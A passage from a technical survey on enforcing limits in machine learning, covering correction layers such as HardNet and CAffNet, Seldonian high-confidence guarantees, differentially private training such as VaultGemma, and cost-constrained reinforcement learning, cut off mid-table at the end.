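If even 1 percent is too many, an engineer can sometimes write the limit into the model's formula. As Min and Azizan (2024) point out in *HardNet*, some standard components of neural networks already do this. A sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. To keep a pump between 30 and 80 percent, the engineer can define

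speed = 30 + 50 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and let the network produce z. Whatever z is, the speed stays in range. The limit holds for every input, including inputs unlike any training record, and the extra computing is negligible.

Monotonic models use the same idea. A model is monotonic in an input if raising that input, with all others unchanged, never lowers the prediction. The plant's engineer might require that predicted power never fall as outdoor temperature rises. In a linear formula, the engineer can ensure this by writing the temperature's coefficient as e^w and letting training adjust w, since e^w is always positive. In a neural network, the engineer can make every parameter on the paths from temperature to prediction non-negative, and use only activation functions (the simple curves applied between layers) that never fall as their input rises. The prediction is then a sum of terms that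 rise or stay level as the temperature rises.

A model's form may exclude more than the engineer intended. If all the weights are non-negative and the activation is the common ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the network can produce only curves that stay straight or get steeper. A real plant's power draw levels off once every chiller is running at full capacity, and this network could not fit that curve. This is approximation error, so more records would not reduce it, but a different activation function might.

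### Solvers inside the training loop

Many limits have no known suitable formula. Around 2020, several groups instead used constraint solvers, programs that search for values that meet a list of conditions.

*Teaching the Old Dog New Tricks* (Detassis, Lombardi and Milano, 2020) describes a method, Moving Targets, that imposes limits by changing the labels a model learns from rather than the model itself. The model first trains on the original labels. A solver then finds new labels that meet the limit while staying close to both the original labels and the model's predictions, so that the model has a chance of learning them. The model trains on the new labels, and the two steps alternate for 15 rounds. Because the solver changes only the labels, the method works with any supervised model.

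They tested the method on seven public datasets with between 150 and 92,650 records. For five of them, the limit required predictions to be spread almost evenly over the classes. On a set of red wines with very uneven classes, a neural network's accuracy on the training records fell from 70.9 to 50.6 percent. Even the best evenly spread set of labels would match only 52.5 percent of the originals, so nearly all of the loss came from the limit rather than the method. A penalty method reached only 17 percent.

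For the other two datasets, the limit required a measure of racial disparity to fall to a fifth of its level in the training data. On census records, accuracy fell from 86.7 to 84.1 percent and the predictions nearly met the limit. Adjusting the labels once, without alternation, met it fully with 86.5 percent accuracy. On crime data, a multiplier method met the limit and predicted more accurately than Moving Targets.

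Moving Targets has no general guarantee, even on the training records. On new records, the neural network's violation measure ranged from 0.7 to 5.7 times its training value. The method also needs about sixteen training runs instead of one, plus the solver's time, although the solver handled 74,120 records on a laptop.

Perez, Ament and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Machine Learning*, used a solver to handle limits on combinations, such as which sensors a machine can carry within a budget. The solver trains a model with every sensor available, then splits the problem into a branch that must include a certain sensor and a branch that must not, and keeps splitting. If the best model in a branch is worse than a model within the budget found elsewhere, the solver drops that branch, because adding limits cannot improve it. The search is exact when training is exact, as in linear regression,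 but each branch it explores needs another training run.

The method in *SaDe*, from the same year, gives the strongest guarantee of the three. Its solver works on the model's formula, so it can prove that a limit holds for every input within a stated range, including inputs unlike any record. Training takes five records at a time, and the solver looks for parameters that provably meet every limit and fit as many of the five as possible. It searches only a small box of parameter values, in the direction that should reduce the overall error. If it finds nothing within five seconds, it searches in the opposite direction.

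The researchers tested limits on three tasks. A music classifier had to label any Beatles song pop or rock, and a loan model had to refuse applicants with no credit history and an income below $5,000. A third model had to keep a household's predicted expenses within its income and its spending on going out within 5 percent of income. For comparison, the researchers trained the same linear models with penalties and used the solver to search for violations close to the training records. It could construct one near 9 percent of the songs and 77 percent of the households, but it found none for loans. Penalties can therefore sometimes produce a fully compliant model, but nobody could have relied on that in advance.

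The guarantee had little effect on accuracy. The provably compliant models scored 80.8 percent on music, against 82.9 for models trained with penalties, and 78.0 percent on loans, against 78.4. Their error on household expenses was lower. None of these differences was significant. The researchers excluded test records that broke the rules, which seems fair because a compliant model should disagree with those records. Training took about 2, 6 and 30 times as long on the three tasks, and the solver could not handle neural networks.

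Training without limits and then switching any forbidden answer to the best permitted one did just as well on the music and loan tasks, with much less computation. This doesn't work so simply for household expenses, because there are many ways to trim a budget that exceeds income.

### Correcting every answer

Projection is a general rule for such corrections. It replaces a forbidden answer with a permitted one, ideally the nearest. If a network proposes a pump speed of 90 percent and the maximum is 80, the projection is 80. Min and Azizan give an example with two outputs, 3 and 5, where the first must be at least as large as the second. The nearest permitted pair is 4 and 4. For a single limit of the form a·y ≤ b, the formula is

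corrected y = y − a × max(0, a·y − b) / (a·a).

In the example, a = (−1, 1) and b = 0. The excess a·y is 2 and a·a is also 2, so the correction adds 1 to the first output and subtracts 1 from the second.

With several limits, finding the nearest permitted answer usually requires running a solver for every input. Min and Azizan's HardNet avoids this by producing a permitted answer that may not be the nearest. It handles affine limits, which keep weighted sums of the outputs between two bounds, and the weights and bounds can change with the input. One matrix formula brings any sum that is out of bounds back within them and leaves the other sums unchanged. This correction is the network's last layer in both training and use, so the parameters adapt to it.

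The limits then hold for every input, provided that some answer meets all of them at once and the weighted sums are independent of one another, so there can be no more sums than outputs. Min and Azizan also prove that the extra layer doesn't reduce what the network can express. If the true answers meet the limits, the correction can increase the network's error by at most a fixed factor, so a network that could get arbitrarily close to those answers without the layer still can with it. The theorem does not cover how well or how fast the network trains.

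In the first test, a network learned a curve from 50 points, all in the middle of the range, under limits that covered the whole range. Its mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for a network without limits and 2.36 for one with penalties. The limits supplied information about the ends of the curve, where there were no points.

In a second test, networks had to solve optimisation problems with 100 unknowns and 100 limits. The test included DC3, an earlier method that adjusts each answer in small steps to bring it within the limits.

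| Method | Objective (lower is better) | Limits broken, of 100 | Time on test set | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | −14.28 | 0 | 1,182 ms | none |
| Network without limits | −27.43 | 62 | 0.32 ms | 78 s |
| Network with penalties | −13.13 | 50 | 0.37 ms | 78 s |
| DC3 | −12.57 | 0 | 9.61 ms | 3,607 s |
| HardNet | −14.10 | 0 | 6.69 ms | 1,344 s |

The network without limits had the lowest objective only because it left out most of the problem. Among the methods that broke no limits, HardNet came within about 1.3 percent of the conventional solver's objective and ran about 177 times faster than the solver. But it took about 21 times as long to produce an answer, and 17 times as long to train, as the network without limits.

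In a third test, a simulated vehicle had to steer around two obstacles. HardNet's routes met every safety condition and had an average score of 519, where lower is better. A network that ignored the obstacles scored 422, and one that was penalised for breaking the conditions scored 480 but still broke them slightly. Some of HardNet's 23 percent increase over the network that ignored the obstacles must be unavoidable, because a safe route has to go around them. Training took 370 minutes instead of 256.

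*Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (2026) uses a HardNet layer to keep a model's predictions within known constraints. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to curved limits, for which no single formula works. Its layer approximates the limits by straight lines near the current answer, takes a partial step towards meeting them, and repeats this 500 times. In a steering problem with 50 unknowns and 80 limits, the quantity being minimised was on average 1.4 percent higher than with a conventional solver, against 24.8 percent higher for a penalised network. The guarantee is weaker than HardNet's. Under certain conditions on the limits' shape, enough steps reduce violations below any chosen tolerance, but small violations remained after 500 steps.

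HardNet's restriction on the number of limits is a practical problem because real machines often have more limits than controls. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed in *CAffNet* that when that happens, HardNet's corrected answer can still be forbidden. Their own layer tries combinations of limits, computes a correction for each, discards those that break any other limit, and keeps the one closest to the network's original answer. If any permitted answer exists, at least one of these corrections is permitted. However, the number of combinations grows very quickly, reaching 1,023 with five outputs and eleven one-sided limits.

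On an optimisation task of that size, CAffNet broke no limits, while HardNet and a penalised network missed nearly every equality, though only by small amounts. CAffNet's objective was also closer to the conventional solver's than theirs. It took 1,298 milliseconds to answer 1,000 test cases, about 1,100 times as long as the penalised network but a twentieth of the solver's time. A version that tries fewer combinations took 714 milliseconds and did equally well. The layer guarantees that answers stay within the limits, but it doesn't guarantee their quality. When Zhao and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, inside the same layer, it also broke no limits, but its objective was slightly worse than the penalised network's.

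In their robot test, CAffNet steered around three obstacles without a collision, but its cost was about twice that of the penalised network, which hit them. The comparison doesn't show how much of the increase is unavoidable for any safe controller and how much came from this particular layer. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) describes the increase caused by correction layers in general as poorly understood, particularly when they change the network's answer a lot. Training with the layer in place seems to matter. When Zhao and colleagues attached the same correction to a network trained without it, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal.

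## Can a user set a limit and get a guarantee, and how much data does that take?

A correction layer can guarantee a limit that an engineer can write as a condition on each answer, such as a maximum pump speed. Many limits can't be written that way. For example, a university may want its grade predictions to be no harsher on women than on men, and a doctor may want a new insulin setting not to cause more episodes of low blood sugar. Whether a model meets such a limit depends on people who are not in its data, so nobody can check this by reading the model's formula, and the best available guarantee is statistical.

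### What the user asks for

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a way for users to ask for such guarantees. The user supplies a measure of unwanted behaviour, g, scaled so that anything above zero is unacceptable, and a tolerance, δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the training data, a is the algorithm and a(D) is the model it produces from that data. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

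Only the data is random in the formula. A finished model either meets the limit or doesn't. If δ = 0.05 and many operators each collected their own records and ran the algorithm, at most about 5 percent of them would get a model that breaks the limit.

The user doesn't need to know which models those are. On the University of Massachusetts' *AI Safety* page, the researchers give the example of a user who types

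| FN[male] − FN[female] | ≤ 0.1,

where FN is the false negative rate, in this case the share of strong students whom the model expects to do badly. In the insulin example, the user only has to look at past blood sugar readings and mark the ones that went too low. Unlike the weight of a penalty, these inputs mean something to a person who knows the application but not the mathematics.

### The split, the candidate and the test

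A typical Seldonian algorithm splits the records into two parts. It uses one part to train a candidate model, aiming for low error while also predicting whether the model will pass a later test. For that test, it measures the candidate's unwanted behaviour on the other part and calculates an upper bound that the true value exceeds with probability at most δ. The algorithm returns the candidate if the bound is zero or lower, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

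The split matters because a search through many models will find some that look acceptable by luck. If a program tests 100 bad models on the same records, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing, at least one may well pass. For the same reason, an operator who gets "No Solution Found" and keeps trying new candidates on the same test records loses the guarantee.

Too little data can lead to "No Solution Found", and so can limits that contradict each other. For example, suppose women's grades are 0.3 points higher than men's on average, and a user wants the gap between the two groups to be below 0.05 in both the model's average prediction and its average error (prediction minus actual grade). No model can meet both limits, because a model that predicts the same average for both groups has a gap of 0.3 in its average errors. The algorithm should nearly always return no model in this case.

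This is harmless if the operator has an existing system to fall back on. Thomas and colleagues concede that their approach may not suit cases that require a new decision.

"No Solution Found" also counts as a success under the guarantee, which makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds. Suppose every candidate the algorithm trains slightly breaks the limit. The test rejects at least 95 percent of them, so the guarantee holds, but every model that passes breaks the limit. An operator whose algorithm rarely returns a model has reason to be wary of any it does return.

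### How many test cases?

Suppose the cooling plant's operator wants the hall to overheat on fewer than 10 percent of days, and a candidate model let it overheat on 8 percent of the test days. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of days needed to be sure. For m independent cases that each either break the limit or don't, it guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

true rate ≤ observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

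The last term must be at most 0.02. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so m must be about 3 / (2 × 0.02²), or 3,750 test days, which is more than ten years. Counting hours instead of days would be quicker, but the formula requires independent samples, and neighbouring hours are not independent.

| Observed rate | Test cases needed to certify a rate below 10 percent |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 150 |
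| 5 percent | 600 |
| 8 percent | 3,745 |
| 9 percent | 14,979 |

As with the tolerance in PAC learning, halving the margin takes four times the data. Raising the confidence takes much less extra data. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 increases the number of examples needed only from 3,745 to 5,757. The operator therefore needs far less data if the model stays well clear of the limit, although the wider margin may reduce performance.

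Even with 3,745 cases, a model whose true rate is 8 percent will fail about half the time, because its observed rate will be above 8 percent. To pass 95 percent of the time, it needs about 7,000 cases. If the limit applies to a group that makes up 5 percent of the population, collecting 7,000 cases from that group takes about 140,000 test records.

Hoeffding's inequality needs so much data because it holds for any distribution of results. Student's t-test, a standard method that assumes the average is normally distributed, would certify the 8 percent model with about 500 cases. Its assumption is nearly true for large samples but can fail badly for small ones. If the hall doesn't overheat on any of the first ten days, the t-test puts the upper bound at zero, although a model that lets the hall overheat on one day in ten has a 35 percent chance of producing ten days without overheating. Thomas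 and colleagues call algorithms that rely on approximations like this "quasi-Seldonian".

They measured the difference on artificial data about job applicants, limiting how much a linear model could favour one group. The version using Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 records to return a model more often than not, and the t-test version needed about 10,000. In 200 trials at each data size, the Hoeffding version never broke the limit, and the t-test version broke it less than 5 percent of the time, as promised.

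### Student grades

Thomas and colleagues then used real records from 43,303 Brazilian university students. They predicted each student's average grade over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exam scores. They required the average prediction errors for women and men to differ by at most 0.05 points, with δ = 0.05.

| Method | Women's average error minus men's (grade points) |
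|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | −0.27 |
| Linear regression, penalty weight 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Linear regression, penalty weight 1 | −0.04 |
| Three quasi-Seldonian versions | 0.01 to 0.03 |

The standard methods predicted grades that were too low for women and too high for men. The heavier penalty nearly solved the problem, but Thomas and colleagues estimate that it would still break the limit more than 5 percent of the time. Because they had to meet the limit, the quasi-Seldonian versions had a slightly higher squared error than the standard methods.

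These versions returned a model in all 43,303 runs. Each run left out only one student, so all the runs used almost the same data and are weak evidence of how often the method would fail on new records.

A second experiment tested this better. The task was to predict whether a student's average would be at least 3.0, and Thomas and colleagues drew 250 training sets of each size. They tried five definitions of fairness:

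- Demographic parity requires the same share of positive predictions for each group.
- Disparate impact, as they measured it, requires the smaller of those shares to be at least 80 percent of the larger.
- Equal opportunity requires equal false negative rates.
- Predictive equality requires equal false positive rates.
- Equalized odds requires both rates to be equal.

The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms broke the limit less than 5 percent of the time for every definition of fairness and every data size. Two existing methods designed for fairness each failed under at least one definition, and with small training sets they often failed even under the definitions they were built for. With little data, the Seldonian algorithms often returned no model, and some of the models they did return were less accurate. With enough data, they were about as accurate as the best alternatives, many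 of which were unfair.

The limits were fairly loose, however. Positive prediction rates could differ by up to 15 percentage points under demographic parity, and false negative rates by up to 20 points under equal opportunity. Tighter limits would have needed more data and might have reduced accuracy further.

### Insulin doses

The medical experiment concerned a formula that tells a person with type 1 diabetes how much insulin to inject before a meal:

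dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR.

The parameters CF and CR differ from person to person. If CR is too small, the dose is too large and blood sugar can fall dangerously low. A doctor proposes a range for each parameter, and the algorithm looks for narrower ranges that work better. The limit was that low blood sugar must not become more common than under the doctor's ranges, with δ = 0.05.

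Thomas and colleagues ran the experiment on a simulated adult, using software that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. There were only 27 candidate ranges, so the algorithm didn't need to split the data and could test every candidate on all of it, with a stricter threshold for each test. For comparison, a standard algorithm picked the candidate it predicted would do best. Its objective already penalised low blood sugar twice as heavily as high blood sugar.

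The standard algorithm always changed the doctor's ranges, and with little data the change often made low blood sugar more common. It needed about 75 days of data before 95 percent of its changes met the limit. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never broke the limit in 200 trials at each amount of data. It sometimes returned a change with one month of data, often with about 75 days, and always with about five months.

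In this case the limit made the patient wait some time, though much of the wait was for data that the standard algorithm also needed to be safe. But the guarantee was only that the treatment would not get worse. The doctor's ranges included settings that caused frequent low blood sugar, so a change could meet the limit and still leave the treatment unsafe.

### A language model with a safety test

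Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the same steps to small language models. They trained one model to score answers for helpfulness and another for harm. The language model had to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a threshold. They trained it with a stricter threshold to make it more likely to pass the test.

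With 1,000 training samples and δ = 0.1, every candidate passed the test in 30 trials, and none turned out to break the limit. Thirty trials without a failure are barely enough to rule out a 10 percent failure rate with 95 percent confidence. In a larger experiment, with 72,000 training samples and 4,000 reserved for the test, the method met all five thresholds tested. An earlier method that used a multiplier but no test missed the two strictest. Each threshold had only one run, though.

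The extra caution didn't seem to make the answers less helpful. GPT-4 rated the new method's answers more helpful than the earlier method's on 55 of 100 prompts and less helpful on 30. Both methods limited harm, so this comparison doesn't measure how much having a limit at all reduces helpfulness. The guarantee covers only an average score from a learned model of harm. Individual answers can still be harmful, and the scoring model can be wrong.

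*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the models it trains but cannot regulate one that somebody else has already trained. An operator who buys a finished model could still run a safety test on it, but would have no way to repair the model if it failed.

### When the future differs from the past

All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the test records. Suppose a model makes errors on 4 percent of cases in group A and 20 percent in group B, and B makes up a quarter of the test records. The overall error rate is 8 percent, which meets a 10 percent limit. If B later grows to half the population, the rate rises to 12 percent. Testing more of the old records would not have revealed the problem, because the error rate in the old population was in fact 8 percent.

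In *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (2022), Giguere, Metevier and colleagues handle this by asking the user how much each group's share might change. Their algorithm reweights the test records to match each possible population and returns a model only if it passes for the worst-case population. In the example, a user who says that B may grow to half the population would not get this model. On census records and the Brazilian student data, earlier methods sometimes broke their fairness limits after such a shift, while theirs did not. With enough data, it was also as accurate as the others.

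The method works only if the user's range is right and nothing changes within each group. Giguere and colleagues created the shifts themselves by resampling, so both conditions held in their tests. Real shifts may not meet them. As Chittepu and colleagues point out, people may rephrase harmful requests to get around a language model's safeguards, and no record of past prompts will contain the rephrased requests.

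Some fairness limits are more likely than others to hold after certain changes in the population. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers a case where the share of people who succeed changes in one group, but successful and unsuccessful people each look the same as before. Suppose a model accepts 80 percent of those who would succeed and 20 percent of the rest, in both groups. If half of each group would succeed, it accepts 50 percent of each. If the share in one group then falls to 30 percent, the model accepts 38 percent of that group, which breaks demographic parity. Equalized odds still holds, because the error rates have not changed.

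*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) considers another kind of change, where the mix of applicants shifts but similar applicants still have similar results. It finds that demographic parity is potentially most sensitive to this change when the model accepts close to half of a group.

### A limit on what one person's data can change

Differential privacy also lets an operator set a number and get a guarantee. The limit is on how much any one person's data can affect the trained model. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, give the standard definition. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set O of models that training might produce. Then

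Pr(A(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × Pr(A(D′) ∈ O) + δ,

where A is the training procedure, which includes some randomness. Here δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions, not the tolerance in the Seldonian formula. The operator mainly chooses ε, and a smaller ε means more privacy.

To see what ε means, suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain person's data was used in training. If δ is 0, studying the finished model can raise that estimate to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73 percent for ε = 1, 88 percent for ε = 2 and 99.995 percent for ε = 10.

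The usual way to train such a model adds two steps to ordinary training. Ordinary training computes how each record in a batch would change the parameters (the record's gradient) and applies the average. The first added step clips each gradient to a maximum length. If four records would move one parameter by 0.5, 0.8, −0.4 and 20, the average is 5.2, nearly all of it due to the last record. Clipping at 1 reduces the 20 to 1 and the average to 0.475. The second step adds enough random noise to hide whether any one record was included.

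Clipping discards information and the noise adds error. The main remedy is a larger batch, which shrinks the noise in the average over records without changing the average's maximum length.

Google's VaultGemma shows how large the batches have to be. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters, trained privately from the start. The noise on each parameter was about 0.61 times the clipping length, so the total length of the noise over a billion parameters was about 19,000 times the clipping length. In a batch of 1,000 records, the noise in the average would be 19 times as long as the longest possible signal. VaultGemma used batches of about 518,000 records, which reduces the noise to about 4 percent of the longest possible signal.

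### What privacy cost in size and computing

McKenna and colleagues trained models with between 4 million and 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels, and used the results to predict how best to allocate a given amount of computing. With 10²² arithmetic operations, ordinary training works best with about 10 billion parameters, but private training works best with about 100 million because larger batches are a better use of the computing.

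With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, they found that computing beyond about 10²⁰ operations helped little. Improving the model further requires more people's data or a looser ε. Raising only one of the three budgets (data, privacy and computing) brings diminishing returns, while raising them together keeps reducing the noise. By their estimate, a billion-parameter model would be the best choice with data from a billion people, ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. They cite an estimate that, without privacy, about two billion examples are enough to train a model 20 times as large.

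Choosing the right settings can also reduce the computing needed. McKenna and colleagues' best settings used between a hundredth and a fifth as much computing as settings other researchers might have chosen, for similar performance and privacy.

VaultGemma followed these predictions, and its final training loss came within 1 percent of the forecast. It trained on 2,048 chips for 100,000 steps. At 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) per record, it processed about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through its 13-trillion-token dataset. That is about 53,000 tokens per parameter, while the usual recommendation for ordinary training is 20.

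| Benchmark (percent correct) | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (questions about social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Their example is GPT-2, which beat VaultGemma on three of the six benchmarks for which they give both scores. The comparison with Gemma 3 probably overstates how much private training reduces performance, because VaultGemma used the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2.

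*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) later measured factual accuracy, scoring the models' writing on several topics by the share of its factual claims that were supported. On science, VaultGemma scored 39.5 percent, Gemma 3 scored 50.4 percent and GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent. On AI, they scored 43.2, 51.9 and 27.7 percent. Gemma 3 was again the non-private comparison, so these gaps may also reflect factors other than privacy.

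### Whose data does the guarantee cover?

VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not for each person, so someone whose details appear in many documents has much less protection. Some documents also appear up to seven times in the dataset, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For seven copies together, the limit on ε rises to 14, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million. The formal guarantee gives such a text almost no protection, though its actual exposure may be much smaller than the limit allows.

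Sinha and colleagues tested for memorised text by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training data samples and comparing its next 50 with the original. They found no exact or approximate matches, while every earlier Gemma model they tested had produced some. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test probably missed the sequences most likely to be memorised. A random sample would contain few of the most heavily repeated texts, which the guarantee also protects least.

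### Two ways to pay in data

Seldonian algorithms and differential privacy both let a user set a numerical limit and get a guarantee, and both need a lot of data to do it. The number of test cases a Seldonian algorithm needs grows rapidly as the model gets closer to the limit. Differentially private training needs many people's records in each batch to average out the noise it adds, which takes a lot of computing.

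The privacy guarantee holds for any dataset, so it doesn't depend on future data resembling past data. But it covers only what the model reveals about its training data. A model that meets it can still be unfair or give dangerous advice. Making a model fair also doesn't prevent it from revealing its training records.

When data are scarce, a Seldonian algorithm returns no model and the operator keeps the old system. Private training still returns a model, but the noise it adds may make the model too inaccurate to use, and the operator has to test it to find out.

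## How does a learning agent work within a budget of permitted risk?

Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, suits problems in which each decision affects later ones. In a cooling plant, for example, slowing the pumps at noon leaves the hall warmer at one o'clock, whereas predicting one student's grades does not affect the next student. Researchers call the learning system an agent and its rule for choosing actions a policy.

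### Rewards, costs and a budget

The standard framework for limiting an agent is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state, such as the outdoor and hall temperatures, and picks an action, such as a pump speed. It then receives two numbers. The reward r measures progress on the task, for example electricity saved. The cost c measures the unwanted event, for example 1 for every hour above 27 degrees. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.) The agent looks for the policy that maximises

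E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where E is the average over many runs, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less, and d is the cost budget. The total reward in a run is its return. "Cost" in this field means the amount of the unwanted event, not the performance that a limit takes away.

The multiplier method used for other models also applies here. The agent trains on the single number r − λc, which any ordinary algorithm can handle, and the program adjusts the multiplier λ by comparing the average cost of recent runs with d. If λ is 3, an hour above 27 degrees is worthwhile only if it saves more than 3 units of electricity. Where the method works, λ settles near the budget's shadow price.

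The budget applies to the finished agent, not to its training. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tracked four methods as they trained simulated robots on eight tasks. On two of the tasks, every method went noticeably over budget during training, because an agent has to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it. On a third, which limited a humanoid robot's speed, one method's average overshoot during training was larger than the whole budget, although it met the budget by the end. These violations do no harm in a simulator, but in a real cooling plant each one would leave a hall too hot.

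### Taking actions away

If an action must never happen, the operator can use action masking to remove it from the agent's options before the agent chooses. Suppose a policy chooses pump speeds of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the operator forbids 20 percent, the program sets its probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17.

A shield intervenes when an action would be unsafe, usually by replacing it. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that shields can enforce rules about sequences of events, such as a ban on restarting a pump within five minutes of stopping it. A shield for the hall temperature has to account for more than the next minute. At 26.9 degrees on a hot afternoon, a low pump speed may keep the hall below 27 for the next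 minute but leave it too warm for any speed to do so in the minute after. The shield therefore has to keep the plant out of every state from which exceeding the limit is unavoidable, and identifying those states requires an accurate model of the plant.

Removing bad actions should speed up learning, since the agent has less to explore. Ten pump speeds and three decisions give 1,000 possible sequences, and masking half the speeds reduces that to 125. The gain is small if the agent would have dropped the bad speeds after a few trials anyway. If the mask is too cautious and covers the best action, the agent can't learn to use that action, however long it trains.

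An agent trained this way can come to depend on the mask, because it learns nothing about actions it never takes. Suppose its reward is minus the electricity used, and it starts with an estimate of zero for every speed. Training pushes the estimates for the permitted speeds below zero, while the estimate for the forbidden speed stays at zero and is now the highest. If somebody removes the mask, the agent will choose the forbidden speed. A shield that replaces actions can cause a worse problem if the training records pair the agent's forbidden choice with the reward from the replacement, because the agent then learns that the forbidden choice works well. The engineer can avoid this by recording the action the plant actually took, and can also penalize each replacement slightly so that the agent learns not to need the shield.

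Adding the limit late has its own problems. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents without any limit for the first half of training, then taught them to stay within a budget in the second half. This helped on only one of four difficult tasks. On another, in which a robot arm reaches for a target among hazards, all but one method ended up over budget. Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem when they added their robot's correction layer only after training.

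### When the average hides bad runs

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) gives a small example of what can go wrong with a limit on the average. The example amounts to an agent that earns one point each time it presses a button, and the run ends when it stops pressing. The average total may not exceed 1. If the agent cannot see how often it has pressed, the best it can do (ignoring the discount γ) is to toss a coin each time to decide whether to press. Half of its runs then end with 0 points, a quarter with 1 and a quarter with 2 or more. The average is exactly 1, so no policy within the limit scores better, even though a quarter of the runs exceed 1.

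An agent that can see its running total could press once and stop every time. But a limit on the average gives it no reason to prefer this to the coin, because both policies average 1. So Moghimi and Ávila Pires limit the overruns instead:

E[max(0, total cost − b)] ≤ 0,

where b is the budget for a single run. With b = 25, an agent whose cost is 20 in every run has an average overrun of zero. An agent whose cost is 0 in half its runs and 40 in the rest has the same average cost but an average overrun of 7.5.

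Unlike an ordinary multiplier agent, theirs sees how much of the budget is left and estimates the whole distribution of its future cost, since the average alone doesn't reveal overruns. It also starts each training run with a random budget between 0 and 30 and has a separate multiplier for each of 31 budget levels, so the operator can later choose a new budget without retraining it.

They also had to allow a tiny tolerance. An overrun can't be negative, so without the tolerance the multiplier can rise but never fall, and an agent that did badly early in training stays overcautious. On one driving task with a budget of zero, a tolerance of one millionth raised the return from 13.3 to 26.2 and the average cost from 0.8 to 1.5.

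### What it cost to limit the overruns

The driving task was CarGoal1 from Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. A car drives to one goal after another and incurs cost when it enters a hazard. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained each version of their agent five times and tested each trained agent on 1,000 runs with a budget of 25.

| Agent | Return | Average cost | Runs over budget | Average cost of those runs |
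|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable budget, average limited | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Adjustable budget, overruns limited | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Fixed budget, average limited | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Fixed budget, overruns limited | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

Both agents whose risk was limited on average met their budget on average but exceeded it in about a third of their runs, often by a wide margin. Limiting these overruns removed about three quarters of them for the agent with an adjustable budget and lowered its return by only 2 percent. For the agent with a fixed budget, it removed nearly all of them but lowered the return by 18 percent.

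The 2 percent figure understates the loss, because the adjustable agent with the average limit was a weak baseline. The adjustable agent with limited overruns gives up about 10 percent compared with the best average-limited agent in the table. The 18 percent figure probably overstates the loss, since that agent used only 2.9 of the 25 units it could have used in every run.

Lowering the limit on average cost is simpler if the operator can retrain the agent. A plain multiplier agent trained with a budget of 5 returned 35.5 on the same task with an average cost of 5.6, a higher return and a lower average cost than the adjustable agent with limited overruns. It may still overrun more often, but with an average of 5.6, at most about 22 percent of its runs can have a cost above 25, and the true share is probably well below that.

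CarGoal1 is also one of the cheaper cases. On CarButton2, where the car has to press buttons among moving obstacles, limiting the overruns of the adjustable agent cut them from 47.3 to 17.8 percent of runs but lowered the return from 7.5 to 4.7. (The average-limited agent had an unfair advantage there, since its average cost of 30.6 was over the budget.)

On two tasks the new limit didn't reduce overruns. With HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with a speed limit, the adjustable agent overran in 19.2 percent of runs under the overrun limit and never under the average limit. The overruns were small, about 2 units. The agent seems to have used almost exactly 25 units per run and sometimes gone slightly over. Under the overrun limit, the penalty depends on the size of an overrun, so many tiny ones add very little to it.

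### What a looser budget buys

Since the adjustable agent can run with any budget, an operator can test several budgets and see how much return each one gives. The figures below are for the version with limited overruns.

| Task | Budget 0 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
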